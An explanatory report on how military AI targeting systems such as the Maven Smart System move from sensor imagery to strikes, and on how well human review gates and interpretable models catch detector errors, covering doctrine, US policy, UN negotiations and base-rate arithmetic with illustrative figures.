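# Human review and interpretable models as safeguards in military AI targeting

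## How an image becomes a target

Armed forces use machine-learning software to search images from drones, satellites and radar for vehicles, buildings and people, and they attack some of what it finds. They use software mostly because cameras collect far more imagery than analysts can look at. The software searches all of it, and people judge the small part it picks out. Two safeguards against wrongful attacks recur in the policies and technical papers on the subject: a person must decide before anyone uses force, and the model should show reasons that the person can check. How much either safeguard can help depends on the kind of mistake and on where it arises in the many steps between an image and a strike.

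### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The best-known system of this kind comes from Project Maven, a US military programme. It began in 2017, when Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating a team to bring AI into military operations and put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces the programme's development through interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. One reason for the programme was a backlog of imagery. Drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of the footage was never watched. Satellites add still more images to review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst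 would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The models had already reached US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting, which Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*.

"Maven" is now the name of a whole programme, which includes the models that recognise objects in images. People use the results through software called the Maven Smart System. It puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents from many sources on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user can look at an object that a model has found, confirm or correct its label, compare the aircraft or guns within reach,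 order a strike and watch the result. Large language models, which were added later, answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to bring it to thousands of users at five commands. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

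The most quoted figure about the Maven Smart System compares staff numbers. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US cell that handled urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises, matched that cell's performance with about 20. CSIS and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeat the comparison, but both take it from Probasco, so it rests on one report. It also compares a war with exercises in which units fired at practice targets, and it measures efficiency, not how often either cell picked the wrong object. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. If 20 people shared that load evenly and did nothing else, they would have 72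 seconds for each decision.

### From sensor to strike

Soldiers often call the sequence a "kill chain". Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists its links as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planners use a longer scheme, the joint targeting cycle, which *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) divides into six phases: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing which weapons would work, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Militaries use AI mainly in target development, weapons analysis and execution. The phases overlap in practice, but it is still possible to follow one image through them.

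Suppose a drone films a lorry standing beside a walled compound. People sent the drone there when they divided the available aircraft and satellites among the things commanders wanted to know. Its video then goes to a detector, a model that marks objects in an image and gives each a label and a score. Operators choose which detector to run and can turn it off. Probasco found that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps turned algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. On one occasion, when the weather had changed, they worked with the developers to improve a model that was performing worse.

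In the Maven Smart System, the lorry now appears on an analyst's screen inside a yellow box. It is a candidate, an object or place that a detector or database flags as a possible target. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. The analyst is the first of several reviewers, the people who accept or reject a candidate. Legal advisers and commanders review it later.

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary", so correctly labelling an object as a lorry is not enough to make it a target. The doctrine distinguishes physical characteristics, such as location, shape, size and heat or radar signature, from functional ones, such as what the object does, how active it is and whom it serves. Sensors can detect physical characteristics, but functional ones are "often difficult to discern" and have to be worked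 out from known facts. Analysts therefore check the lorry against intercepted messages, informants' reports, earlier images and databases, using software to retrieve the material. Cukor estimates that before such tools, 97 percent of the effort went on gathering data and 3 percent on analysing it.

Staff also check the compound against a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) has separate procedures for verifying that list and for recording changes in a place's status. Other specialists measure the exact coordinates. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) requires them to practice this skill regularly.

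Planners next estimate civilian harm. They compare the probable effects of several weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Software can calculate a blast radius or a likely number of casualties. The people who run the estimate qualify through a five-day course that includes 12 hours of practical exercises, according to the syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). Dorsey worries that the resulting number may replace the commander's legally required judgment about whether the expected harm is excessive for the military gain.

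The file then reaches an approval gate, where a person must decide whether the candidate target can proceed. A commander normally makes this decision, but the most sensitive targets go up to the secretary of defense or the president. The software passes the request along the chain of command and ranks the available aircraft or guns by time, distance and fuel. A crew carries out the strike. Targeting staff then review video from the weapon to judge what it hit, and the software stores their findings.

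Those findings inform the next round of targeting. Mission reports update estimates of where enemy forces are, and commanders use those estimates to set objectives, so a mistaken assessment can later be used as evidence. Mistakes also pass from one step to the next within a round. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, presented the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* and described AI targeting systems as several algorithms in a row, each with its own flaws and each feeding the next.

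### What a detector produces, and four ways to be wrong

A detector outputs only a rectangle around part of the picture, a label from a fixed list, and a confidence score for that label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a submarine scans the sea through its periscope camera. One model finds the ships and crops them out, and a second sorts each ship into one of 20 types learned from a naval reference database. For a picture of a whaling boat, the second model gave 28 percent to "training ship", a more or less civilian type, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. Its training data apparently included no whaling boats, and it could only choose from its list, so it spread its confidence over other types.

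In wide-area aerial video, a vehicle may be only a few moving dots, and the software can estimate little more than its rough size, speed and direction. Someone also has to set a threshold, the minimum score a detection needs to appear on screen. Lowering it shows more real objects but also more false detections.

The simplest error is the missed object. The detector draws no box, so nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that one system identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time from more than 100,000 video streams a month. People or other sensors have to find the other 30 percent. A detector can also miss civilians, although militaries tend to think of misses as enemies who get away. If it misses a civilian, the estimate of civilian harm starts from too low a count. Human observers also miss things. Shabibi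 reports that in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle they had overlooked, and US helicopters attacked it. Whether the men inside were civilians is still in dispute.

Every other error ends in a false alarm, a candidate that is not a lawful military target. The cause may be a wrong label, such as a whaling boat labeled as a patrol boat. Wrong labels are more common when a model works in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany to show why a model that finds flooded buildings in Houston may fail in the other two places. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the military example of a model that learned to recognize vehicles in forests and misidentifies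 them in a desert. Both examples are illustrations, not error rates from the field.

A false alarm can also occur when the label is correct. In another scenario from Anneken and colleagues, an enemy armoured vehicle leaves a demilitarised zone and stops near a school. A drone sent to investigate finds wounded soldiers around it. The label "armoured vehicle" is correct throughout, but there is no valid target at any point after the vehicle stops. A better detector would not help, because the mistake would be to treat the label as proof that the vehicle is a valid target.

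The last error is a correct reading of outdated data. The detector correctly finds a building that the database lists as a barracks, but the soldiers moved out years ago. The doctrine in *JP 3-60* accounts for such changes with a category of "temporal characteristics", which includes how long an object stays in one place and how long it remains recognisable as a threat. Anneken and colleagues see the same weakness in language models that look up outside documents before they answer, since the advice will be old or wrong if the documents are. This error is especially hard to catch through human review, because a reviewer who consults the same record will find that it agrees with the machine.

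### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gathers data and makes recommendations, but a person formally decides. Probasco classifies the Maven Smart System as one. An autonomous weapon, as described in a November 2024 United Nations working text that Dorsey quotes, can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

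A system with a "human in the loop" attacks only after a person approves, while a system with a "human on the loop" proceeds unless a person stops it. If the person is busy, asleep or cut off and does nothing, the attack goes ahead only in the second case.

Researchers dispute how firm these lines are. The same detector can serve a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "human-in-the-loop" a vague label, and point to munitions that circle over an area and can switch during a mission between waiting for a person's authorisation and attacking without it. Dorsey argues that people worry less about errors in decision-support software because they assume that the person with the last word will correct them. Yet in recent wars such systems have selected and nominated targets, which is a large part of the decision, leaving the person who gives approval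 to choose among the software's candidates.

### How the two safeguards came together

Human control and checkable reasons first appeared as separate items on lists of AI principles. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's list includes explainability. Anneken and colleagues, who work for the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, merged such lists in their white paper. They argue that a user must be able to overrule the system at any time, and must understand how it reached its result to do so sensibly. They want the human in the loop to be the "final and sole decision-maker" and to see the model's reasons on the screen.

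Those reasons can come from an interpretable model, whose actual steps from image to label a person can read, or from a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure accounts for an opaque model's output, often with a heat map over the picture. The white paper uses a heat map for the whaling boat. The procedure repeatedly hides random parts of the picture, records how the score changes, and colours the parts that affect it most. For the label "patrol boat", the colour is concentrated at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon, concludes that this is a fishing vessel and orders the submarine to dive out of its way. For the rules of engagement in the school scenario, the white paper discusses using knowledge models and decision trees, which a person can inspect directly.

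The harpoon example neatly supports using both safeguards, but the image was specifically chosen, according to the paper that presents it. An officer with the zoom and no heat map might have recognised the harpoon just as well. In the school scenario, the software catches the error: the operator asks whether the armoured vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant answers that it is not. Meanwhile, a second assistant declares a convoy to be a valid target. The operator "verifies this and approves", but the white paper does not describe how the operator verifies it.

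The two safeguards also address the four errors unevenly. A heat map is meant to catch wrong labels and helps little with the other three.

| Error | What the person is meant to do | What the displayed reasons are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Notice it in the raw picture or hear of it from another source, such as a scout on the radio | Nothing, since there is no output to explain |
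| Wrong label | Look closely and correct it | Point to the feature that misled the model, such as the harpoon |
| Right label, not a lawful target | Weigh the surroundings, the rules and the likely harm | Show which rule and which fact the software applied, if that part of it is interpretable |
| Correct reading of outdated data | Supply newer knowledge, or ask how old the record is | Show the record and its date, if the system keeps them |

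## Where the human decision sits

Two armies can truthfully claim to keep a human in the loop and still run very different approval gates. The gates can differ in what the reviewer sees, which question the reviewer must answer, what happens if the reviewer refuses or doesn't answer, and what the software stores.

### What happens at a gate

In the earlier example of the lorry beside the walled compound, the analyst who first reviews the case can watch the drone video with the detector's box and label laid over it. The commander may receive only a set of coordinates, a description, an estimate of civilian deaths and a recommended weapon. Each of these is a conclusion reached by a person or by software. A commander who sees only these conclusions can check whether they are consistent with each other, but not whether the object in the video is a lorry.

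The analyst first decides whether the label is right. The legal adviser then decides whether the law allows an attack on the object, and the commander decides whether to attack it now, with this weapon and this likely harm to civilians. In approving the attack, the commander assumes the other two decisions were correct. If the analyst approved the label without really checking it, the legal adviser and commander are unlikely to find out, because they treat the label as fact.

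A proposed target that a reviewer refuses may leave the system for good, go back for more evidence, or reappear when the detector next sees the same object. If it reappears, one mistaken approval is enough to let the error through despite earlier refusals, so the software should store refusals and show them to the next reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the target is held when the system requires consent but goes forward when the reviewer only has a veto.

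Records are mostly useful after an engagement. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) wanted military software to keep a record linking its inputs to the actions or recommendations that followed. They expected machines to work so fast and operators to trust them so much that people could analyse most engagements only in hindsight. For that analysis, investigators would need the image the reviewer saw, the age of the data and the minutes spent on the case, in addition to a name and a time. They would also need the refusals, because a list of approved strikes doesn't show whether reviewers rejected one candidate in five or one in a thousand.

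### Comparing the designs

Militaries publish little about how long their human review steps take, so a comparison has to rely on simple arithmetic and what is known about a few systems.

A single final gate requires only one review, but that review comes late, when staff have already chosen a weapon and an aircraft may be waiting. With several gates, the person who knows most about each question can answer it, and reviewers can reject a bad candidate before anyone plans a strike on it. But four five-minute reviews take at least 20 minutes, long enough for the lorry to drive off or for a bus to park next to it.

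Later reviews can also be weaker safeguards than they seem. Dorsey describes the risk of anchoring bias, in which the first figure people hear pulls their later judgments towards it. If software estimates the casualties while planners are still choosing a weapon, the commander's judgment may stay close to that estimate even when newer information suggests a different number.

The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" to decide which strikes need approval from a higher level. A strike may go ahead without that approval if the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cutoff. This saves senior officers' time for the strikes that look most dangerous to civilians, but it relies on an accurate estimate. If the detector misses a family in the compound, the estimate may drop below the cutoff, and the case never reaches a senior officer who might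 have asked about the family.

If a proper check takes five minutes, approving 60 candidates one at a time takes five hours. A commander who approves all 60 as a list in a half-hour meeting spends an average of 30 seconds on each. A list can show duplicates or the total harm to one neighbourhood, which individual files don't show. But it is a poor way to catch a wrong label, and Dorsey warns that lists can become so long that staff under time pressure skip verification entirely.

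A person can also approve a group of targets without selecting each one. US policy allows this for a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example of how such an approval can become outdated. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

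Approval can come even before deployment. On ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the upcoming mission and prepares packages of semi-automated and fully automated behaviour, which the captain can later switch on. Feldman and colleagues describe this as a way of fitting the system to its context. It lets people make the judgment calmly and takes no time during an attack, which suits defence against incoming missiles. However, this early review cannot catch the misidentification of a particular aircraft, because the fully automated packages allow the ship to fire without requiring anyone to look at that aircraft first.

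Consent and veto gates differ most when the reviewer has too much to do. Suppose 30 candidates arrive each hour and the reviewer can properly examine 12. With a consent gate, the other 18 wait, and after an eight-hour shift the queue is 144 long. With a veto gate, those 18 go ahead unexamined each hour, so the gate is useless for most of the candidates. The consent gate is not safe either, because a reviewer facing a queue of 144 has a strong reason to look less carefully.

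The same weapon can often run with an operator either "in the loop" or "on the loop". The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone finds a potential target, the operator still makes the final call. According to Just Security, whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choices of the people who field it. They can therefore change how it operates, perhaps quickly, in a war that is going badly.

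A second reviewer catches slips, such as a misread image or a tired analyst's lapse, but only if that reviewer cannot see the first one's answer. Otherwise the second approval is close to a countersignature. Two reviewers need twice the staff time, though they add little delay if they work at the same time. The unit also has to decide what to do when the reviewers disagree. If one refusal is enough to block a strike, the review stops more false alarms but also loses more real targets. Under any rule, a second reviewer does not help when the machine and both reviewers make the same mistake because they rely on the same bad data, such as the database entry for the old barracks.

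A gate may also be selective, with a person reviewing only the images to which the model gives a low confidence score. This saves the most time, but it depends on how reliable those scores are.

### What makes a gate more than a signature

According to Devitt (2022), a person can fairly take moral blame for a decision made with AI only if they know the situation, are able to intervene and are free to choose. Someone who was misinformed or coerced does not normally qualify. These conditions work equally well as a test of a human review step. If nobody could reasonably blame the reviewer for a wrong approval, the review was probably not much of a check.

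To understand the situation, the reviewer needs the source image as well as the label. Devitt recalls an AI model from the covid pandemic whose training data mixed scans of patients standing up with scans of patients lying down. The patients lying down were more often seriously ill, and the model learned to predict risk from a patient's position. A doctor who received only the risk score could not have noticed this, and an officer who receives only "military vehicle" and a percentage has the same problem. Some errors can't be caught from the image alone; in the barracks case, the reviewer needs the date of the database entry.

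Reviewing the evidence also takes time. At the pace US Army leaders hope for, a reviewer would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to compare a label with a picture, but not to watch ten minutes of video to see who comes and goes at the compound.

The skills a reviewer needs depend on what the software does. If it identifies objects, Devitt argues, a person may have to verify the identification, especially for military objects, because models have far fewer pictures of them to learn from than of cats and dogs. If it combines heat images, locations and past movements to infer who is meeting in a house and why, the reviewer needs to know the kinds of cases in which such inferences tend to fail. If it answers questions about the rules of engagement, an expert in those rules has to check its interpretation. Few officers can do all of this, which is an argument for several review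 gates. The skills can also fade. Dorsey worries that commanders who keep following recommendations will lose the ability to weigh military gain against civilian harm for themselves, so they would need regular practice without the software.

A reviewer's formal authority to refuse a target is easily undermined. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, reviewers are more likely to approve. The same happens if superiors count targets approved per day. Devitt fears that layers of software will "nudge or coerce" people into going along with an algorithm's assessment. A reviewer who can refuse only by delaying a waiting aircraft, and must then explain the delay to a superior, is under that kind of pressure even if nobody gives an order.

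Finally, someone must be able to reopen the decision after approving a strike, because a targeted lorry may drive into a market before the missile lands. That person has to keep watching the target and have a working link to the crew or the weapon. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose the final targets on their screens before drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, the drones carried enough AI to adjust their path and attack even after losing the radio signal. That ability is valuable against jamming, but nobody can withdraw the approval once the signal is lost.

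### The rubber-stamp objection

Critics argue that most real gates fail these conditions and that reviewers end up approving whatever the system recommends. Feldman and colleagues made the core of this argument in 2019. They argued that each correct answer makes the operator trust the system a little more, until the operator's attention goes elsewhere. They thought one should generally assume that any handover of control is total once it begins. One of their examples is the US Patriot missile system in Iraq, where trust in the system contributed to attacks on friendly forces. They also expected rivals to push each other to act faster, with people moving first into a supervisory role and then becoming a "killswitch operator" who watches a system that is always on. They called full automation inevitable unless a treaty prevents it.

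Dorsey worries that a casualty figure may replace the commander's judgment, which could happen even if the commander has little trust in machines. When the figure is under a fixed cutoff, the question looks settled before the commander has begun to think about it, and the commander may "rubber-stamp" the calculation. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also sees a threat to meaningful human control in automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Several experiments have measured how often people do this. The dispute over Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, is partly about whether officers did it.

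Defenders of human review reply that commanders keep their legal responsibility whatever software they use, and that armies can train them to use it well. Devitt quotes a version of this argument from Miller, who wrote in 2020 that human control should mean the control commanders need to prevent and suppress violations by their forces. On this view, a commander must understand what a system is for and where it fails, and limit where and for how long it operates. The commander may have to add supervision where many civilians are present. A commander who cannot do these things should not use the system there.

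This reply is right about who is responsible for a strike, and it gives commanders a reason to slow down a review step, which they sometimes do. The soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who switched off failing algorithms had clearly not handed over all control, so Feldman and colleagues overstate their case when they treat any handover as total.

The reply is weaker as an account of how errors get caught. Legal responsibility takes effect after the strike, and only if investigators can trace the mistake to a person. Devitt expects society to punish the operators closest to the strike, with little accountability for the people who created, deployed and maintained the system. Devitt also draws on Neta Crawford, who argues in her work on civilian deaths in war that militaries tend to blame disproportionate harm on a few bad soldiers, when much of it comes from rules, standard procedures and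 training. The same applies to review gates. If a review needs five minutes per candidate and the procedure allows 30 seconds, better training will not make up the difference, and responsibility would have to reach whoever set the limit.

### The legal duty to verify targets

The most important binding rule is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the law requires some way to reopen a decision. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Devitt notes that the Pentagon has changed its guidance to presume that people and objects are civilian until there is proof that they are military.

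Because the duty falls on the people who plan and decide, it applies when they use decision-support systems, just as it does with any other tool. The article does not prescribe a specific review step. An army can meet the duty with one reviewer or five, and there is no minimum review time or number of images to examine. What the duty requires depends almost entirely on the word "feasible", which states usually take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

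AI makes the word "feasible" harder to apply. If software produces candidates five times as fast as staff can check them, an army might argue that checking them all is not feasible. That argument is weak when the army set the pace itself and the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but much stronger when the target is a rocket launcher that will fire within minutes. Dorsey explains that the law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith on the information known at the time. This standard protects an honest mistake, but it should not protect a commander who relied on an old database entry when a phone call would have produced a fresh image.

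### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from 2012. The department updated it in January 2023, the first major change to its policy since 2012, according to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the original version.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on US defences against small drones, said that department policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Lawfare explains that it sets out when a system with a high degree of autonomy needs an extra review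 before development. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the extra review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need".

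The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not formally define "appropriate". US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon and the surroundings. That is a fair point, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a village call for different levels of judgment. But without a definition, a reviewer who has 30 seconds per candidate target cannot show that the review gate violates any specific line of the directive.

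It is doubtful that the directive applies to decision-support systems. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Suppose software proposes a lorry as a target, an officer clicks to approve it, and a piloted aircraft drops the bomb. The definitions don't specify how an operator must select a target, so the approval counts as selection however little the officer looked at, and no weapon in the chain is autonomous.

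This may change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security reported in July that a White House memorandum with the same aim gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security urged the Pentagon to use the update to clarify how it classifies AI that proposes courses of action to commanders, since the existing definitions leave this unclear.

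### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, not only to weapons, so it covers the officer in front of the screen. States that endorse it should train the people who use or approve the use of such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it includes no test of whether the training works.

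States have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have states take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other clauses provide for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", understandable interfaces, training, and a way to deactivate a weapon in good time.

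The draft applies only to lethal autonomous weapons, so it oddly leaves out the people most obviously at risk of automation bias, those who review a decision-support system's recommendations one after another. Its clause on automation bias could still help people who decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon or who supervise one. The draft is stricter about approval in advance. A system still counts as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of its targets, so approving a description of a target does not count as intervening in the target's selection.

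In the last round of drafting, a July 2026 version addressed both safeguards by requiring human judgement and control as well as predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) saw these requirements as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the provisions on explainability and bias.

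On 3 September the group's chair presented a revised draft. The chair had changed one paragraph because "an understanding is difficult to ensure", according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The paragraph now required only that understanding be possible, which is a weaker requirement than somebody actually understanding. The paragraphs on the human role were still so contentious that the chair moved them to an informal meeting that evening.

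The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, its chair later told a United Nations (2026) preparatory committee. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

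At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority of states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference did not adopt it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter report critical of the result, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. At about 2 a.m., it still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition. Since the convention works by consensus, either country can still block binding rules there.

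## How many errors a human check can remove

The number of false alarms that get past a reviewer depends mainly on how rare real targets are, how often the detector marks the wrong object, and how often the reviewer accepts a wrongly marked object. Armies rarely publish these numbers, so the example below uses invented figures. They show how the three factors interact but don't measure how well any real system performs.

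### A worked example

Suppose a detector examines N objects, and a share p of them are lawful military targets. This share is the base rate. The detector marks a share s of the real targets and, wrongly, a share f of everything else. Reviewers who examine candidates properly accept a share a of the true ones and a share b of the false ones. But a share d of all candidates goes through without independent judgement, because the reviewer is in a hurry or trusts the machine. The numbers that pass are then:

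True candidates passed = N × p × s × [d + (1 − d) × a]

False candidates passed = N × (1 − p) × f × [d + (1 − d) × b]

The first term in the brackets covers the candidates that nobody really checks, all of which pass. The second covers the rest, which pass at the reviewer's own rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are military. The detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly marks 5 percent of the other 9,900 as military, which gives 90 true candidates and 495 false ones. Only 15 percent of the candidates are military, even though the detector classifies 95 percent of all objects correctly. Suppose also that a good reviewer, when checking properly, accepts 95 percent of the true candidates and only 10 percent of the false ones.

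| Share passed without independent judgement (d) | True candidates passed | False candidates passed | Share of passed candidates that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |
| One in ten | 86.0 | 94.1 | 48% |
| Half | 87.8 | 272.3 | 24% |
| All | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even when a reviewer checks every candidate, more than a third of the ones they approve are false. If the reviewer approves one candidate in ten without checking it, the number of false candidates approved nearly doubles.

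More skill cannot make up for this. A perfect reviewer who accepts half of the candidates without checking them still passes 247.5 false ones, and the true share rises only from 24 to 27 percent. The value of d therefore matters a great deal, and it has to come from experiments on how often people defer to machines.

### Why rare targets are hard

Most of the false candidates in the example exist because there are so many non-military objects for the detector to misidentify. If the army extends the search to another 10,000 objects, none of them military, the detector adds 500 false candidates and no true ones. The share of candidates that are real after a full review then falls from 63 to 46 percent, although neither the detector nor the reviewer has become less accurate. Where one object in ten is military, as might be true near a front line, two thirds of the candidates are real before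 anyone reviews them. Good results near the front are therefore weak evidence of how well the same software will perform over a city.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer security in 2000, warning that network intrusion detection software is useful only if its false-alarm rate is very low. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, revisits the warning and thinks people still don't grasp how low the rate must be. In the targeting example, it would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for even half of the candidates to be real.

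A 5 percent error rate also adds up quickly within a single scene. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a model that inspects manufactured items in up to 30 image patches and misclassifies about 5 percent of them. For an item with 30 patches, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 percent. The same calculation applies to a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate that looks at a street with 30 civilian vehicles, if the mistakes are unrelated. If they cluster, for example because one street is dusty and the next is clear, more streets will have no false alarms and some will have many.

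The problem is worse for software that picks out people by combining records. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks a million innocent people against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited or calls made. Each attribute matches an innocent person by chance 0.5 percent of the time, so the average person has five matches. The system flags anyone with 15 or more, which would be about 226 people. If it tracked 2,000 attributes and kept the same threshold, it would flag more than 80,000 by the same formula. People who are monitored more closely also have more chance matches, so the false candidates are concentrated among them.

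### Errors that machine and reviewer share

So far the reviewer has had the same chance of catching every false candidate. Now suppose that 40 of the 495 come from an outdated record that the reviewer also trusts, like the database entry for the old barracks. Mistakes that the machine and the reviewer both make are called shared errors. The reviewer approves all 40 and catches nine in ten of the other 455, so another 45.5 pass. In total, 85.5 false candidates and 85.5 true ones pass review, and the share of approved candidates that are true drops from 63 to 50 percent.

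The reviewer in this case checks every file as carefully as before. More time per file would help only if the reviewer used it to find a newer source.

Shared data can also make people too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, study "correlation neglect", in which a person treats a machine's recommendation as separate evidence although both have drawn on the same information. Suppose the database is nine times as likely to list a building as a barracks if it is one than if it is not, and an officer starts out thinking the odds are even. Reading the entry should make the officer 90 percent sure. If the software takes its label from that same entry and the officer counts the label as a second confirmation, the figure rises to almost 99 percent. In the paper's mathematical model, this double counting can make people decide worse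 with a weak AI than without one.

### Why independence matters more than average accuracy

One reviewer, if shown all 9,900 non-military objects, would wrongly accept 10 percent of them, independently of the detector's mistakes, and so passes 10 percent of the 495 false candidates, or 49.5. A second reviewer would wrongly accept only 2 percent of the objects, or 198, but the detector has marked all 198 as well, so they all pass. The second reviewer makes a fifth as many mistakes but lets through four times as many false candidates.

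Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put this into a formula for doctors who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious spots:

Chance that both fail = (chance that the machine fails × chance that the person fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the machine and the reviewer tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is zero for the first reviewer, so the chance that machine and reviewer are both wrong about a non-military object is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. For the second reviewer, the product is 0.1 percent and the covariance adds 1.9 percentage points, which makes the chance 2 percent.

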